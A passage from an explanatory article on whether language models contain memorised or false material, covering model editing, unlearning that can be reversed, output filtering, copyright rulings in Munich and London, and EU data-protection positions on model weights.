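$$\Delta = (V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}})\, K^\top (K_0 K_0^\top + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

$K$ contains the keys for the texts that leak, and $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ contain their present and desired values. $K_0$ contains keys from ordinary Wikipedia text, which keep the edit from disturbing how the model handles other text. One can write the calculation as if the weights held entries, but the edit changes numbers the model also uses for many other texts.

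After Ruzzetti and colleagues edited GPT-J to stop every leak they had found, successful extractions using training text as the prompt fell to 5. They report 2,655 before the edit, but their separate counts add up to 2,179, so the total seems to include one set of 476 email addresses twice. Leaks from prompts that contained only a name fell from 114 to none. GPT-J's scores on general tests barely changed.

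An edit can seem to work if it is tested only with the prompts used to make it. GRACE, one of the alternatives tested, cut GPT-J's email leaks from 537 to 7 with the same 200-token prompts as the edit, but with 100-token prompts, 386 of the original 476 leaks remained. DeMem, another alternative, is an unlearning method that trains a model to paraphrase what it has memorised. It left 88 of 179 email leaks in the smallest model.

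The claim about Ruiz is harder to correct or delete than an email address, because an address has one form, while a model can say in many ways that she designed the footbridge. Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle secrets that depend on context in this way. The method also requires the training text, which an outsider usually can't get. One advantage with a false claim is that the developer can replace it with the right answer instead of a dummy value.

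### Whether unlearned material comes back

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the information in its weights. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used an existing method to edit facts out of GPT-J and then tried to recover them, partly by looking at the model's intermediate layers. With a limited number of guesses for each fact, they succeeded 38% of the time.

Ordinary technical changes can also bring back deleted information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory. Models trained to unlearn a set of texts while keeping their other abilities still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. This kind of unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so a changed weight and its original can round to the same number.

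Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) had models unlearn a group of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The facts were independent, so the retraining didn't give away the answers. The models still recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy. The facts must have remained in the weights in some form, and unlearning had mostly suppressed them.

None of these experiments tested Ruzzetti and colleagues' method, so its edits may last longer. But a developer that has removed the footbridge claim should test for it again after every later change to the model, using new wordings and many samples.

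### Filtering the output

A filter checks a model's output before it reaches the user and blocks certain statements. A developer can add one within hours, so filtering is the most likely response to a complaint. But anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter, and the filter may miss a reworded statement. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, in which information remained recoverable even when a system prevented exact reproduction.

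A narrow filter would block "Ruiz designed the collapsed footbridge" but might miss "the engineer behind the bridge that fell". A filter on her name would block both, but it would also block everything accurate about her or any other Ana Ruiz. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about him.

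Later that year, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had once falsely said he was sentenced to prison for bribery.

### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Ruiz has a reason to demand that the developer change the weights if they contain the claim about her; otherwise, she can only demand better output. Courts have considered whether weights contain particular material mostly in copyright cases, where the answer determines whether a model is itself a copy.

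The fullest ruling is from Munich, where GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law.

The court inferred this from the outputs. GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for lyrics, such as the chorus of "Atemlos". The legal blog TechnoLlama reports that GEMA had turned web search off, so the model couldn't have found the lyrics online, and that nobody disputed that they were in the training data. The court thought the matches too long and complex to be coincidence, which left memorisation as the only explanation. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT merely strings together likely words and doesn't always answer the same way,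 but the court did not think this mattered.

The inference resembles the scientific test for memorisation but lacks its controls. TechnoLlama mentions outputs containing just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and as few as 15 words of some other songs, with mistakes. The 25-word and 15-word passages are shorter than researchers usually require. On the other hand, GEMA gave the model little more than a title, without the preceding text. The inference seems sound for 70 words and weaker for 15. GEMA could have strengthened it by also asking for songs released after the training cutoff.

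The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its outputs and in the model, to disclose its use of them and to pay damages. When TechnoLlama later asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken", it refused on copyright grounds, but a refusal does not change the model itself. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote about it, and Meese thought an appeal very likely. The same chamber has since ruled against the music generator Suno and, as Conventus Law reports, again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction.

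A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main copyright claim against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the rulings directly contradictory, because the London judge held that the weights contain learned patterns and not the photographs.

The conflict is narrow enough that a court could agree with the Getty judge about the image model and with the Munich court about the lyrics. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, so the judge did not have to decide what a set of near-exact outputs would prove. She ruled on a model that, on the evidence before her, did not store the works. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025.

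Legal scholars disagree about what it should mean for a model to "contain" a text. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that a model has memorised a text if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text, and that such a model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only when extraction is straightforward, though they dislike that result as policy.

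The difference could be large in practice, because most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code* could not be extracted in a realistic number of attempts. Whether the model contains those passages depends on what counts as "possible".

### What the EU's Court of Justice may decide

The Munich court saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice and pointed out that a Hungarian case, C-250/25, would clarify the law anyway, but the Court may not answer that case's questions about training. In the case, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. On 3 November 2026 an adviser to the Court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the company's articles. Szpunar (2026) still discusses those questions in *Opinion of Advocate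 General Szpunar*, but warns that some of his views on them are provisional.

Under one of those views, an exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. The Munich court had applied the exception to assembling the training data, but not to the memorisation that followed.

Most of the Advocate General's advice in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) concerns articles that a chatbot fetches while answering. He thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights in two situations: when the chatbot has got around a paywall or similar barrier, or when its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts.

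*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's only example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary gave the length, width and depth of a pool that the article never mentioned. Szpunar doubts that the example meets his test.

His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. The law firm Hannes Snellman expects a decision in 2027.

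Even a clear ruling would do little to help Ruiz, because copyright protects wording and her complaint is about a false fact, which a model can express in different words. The songwriters in the Munich case had a similar problem. Meese reports that the court dismissed only the claim that ChatGPT had violated their personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

### Personal data in the weights

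Data protection law covers false information about people, but regulators have disagreed about whether it applies to a model's weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It said that the weights hold relationships between fragments of words, and that an output naming a real person doesn't prove otherwise. The authority concluded that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

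In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining it through ordinary queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

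The Board's test fits the experiments better. Hamburg is right that the weights contain no readable record, but that doesn't explain how a model can reproduce an address with no predictable pattern. The Board asks how likely the data are to come out, which researchers can measure. By that standard, a claim about Ruiz that turned up in the first draft would matter, but a memorised passage that will practically never appear might not. The Board also says an authority may order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully.

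Ruiz has a right to accurate output under both positions. Only the Board's position could also give her a claim to have the weights changed, and a developer could answer that it has no reliable way to comply.

The output alone also doesn't show that there is anything to delete. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

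The model may have recalled or guessed the true details, but it very probably made up the murders. OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to web search, and noyb says the chatbot no longer repeats the story. Holmen still can't tell whether the model would accuse him again with search off. If the model invented the crime, removing pages about him from the training data might make another false accusation more likely, because the model would have fewer facts about him and would have to guess more.
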